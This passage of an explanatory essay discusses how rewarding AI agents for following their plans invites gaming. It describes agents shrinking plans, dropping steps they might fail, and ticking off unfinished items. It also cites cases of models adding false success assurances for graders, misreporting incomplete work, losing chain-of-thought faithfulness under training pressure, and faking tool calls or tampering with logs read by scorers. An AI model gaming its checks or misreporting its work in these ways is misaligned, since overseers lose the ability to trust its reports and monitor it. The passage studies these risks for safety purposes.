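The agent can cut its plan from ten commitments to two and raise its chance of keeping them all from 60% to 90% without working any more reliably. Rewarding the share of commitments kept would remove this advantage, but the agent could still gain by leaving out the step it was most likely to fail. For the export agent, that might well be the test on the largest report.

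The agent could also update its checklist just before each action, or tick items it hadn't finished if the grader didn't check the log. All of these habits would raise adherence scores while making them less informative. The agent could learn them without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward.

This is a general argument, and none of the experiments above rewarded agreement between plans and actions, but related cases suggest that the risk is real. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to simulate the outputs of software tools and learned to add assurances of success. These assurances raised its scores from an LLM judge without making its simulations more accurate. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained the model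 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues' test, the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Private reasoning is subject to similar pressures. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for its style or apparent validity could make it a less faithful record of how the model makes decisions. Training visible answers to look good can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning, because it changes some of the weights that produce it. Avoiding direct rewards may therefore not be enough. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

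Korbak and colleagues allow that some forms of training on reasoning might improve safety enough to outweigh the loss of monitorability. For plans, a more cautious option is to use how closely agents follow them to find runs worth investigating, and to reward agents for final reports that match the log. An agent can't earn that reward by claiming a test it never ran, though it might still learn to report less. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some OpenAI agents expected a scorer to read their trajectories and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.
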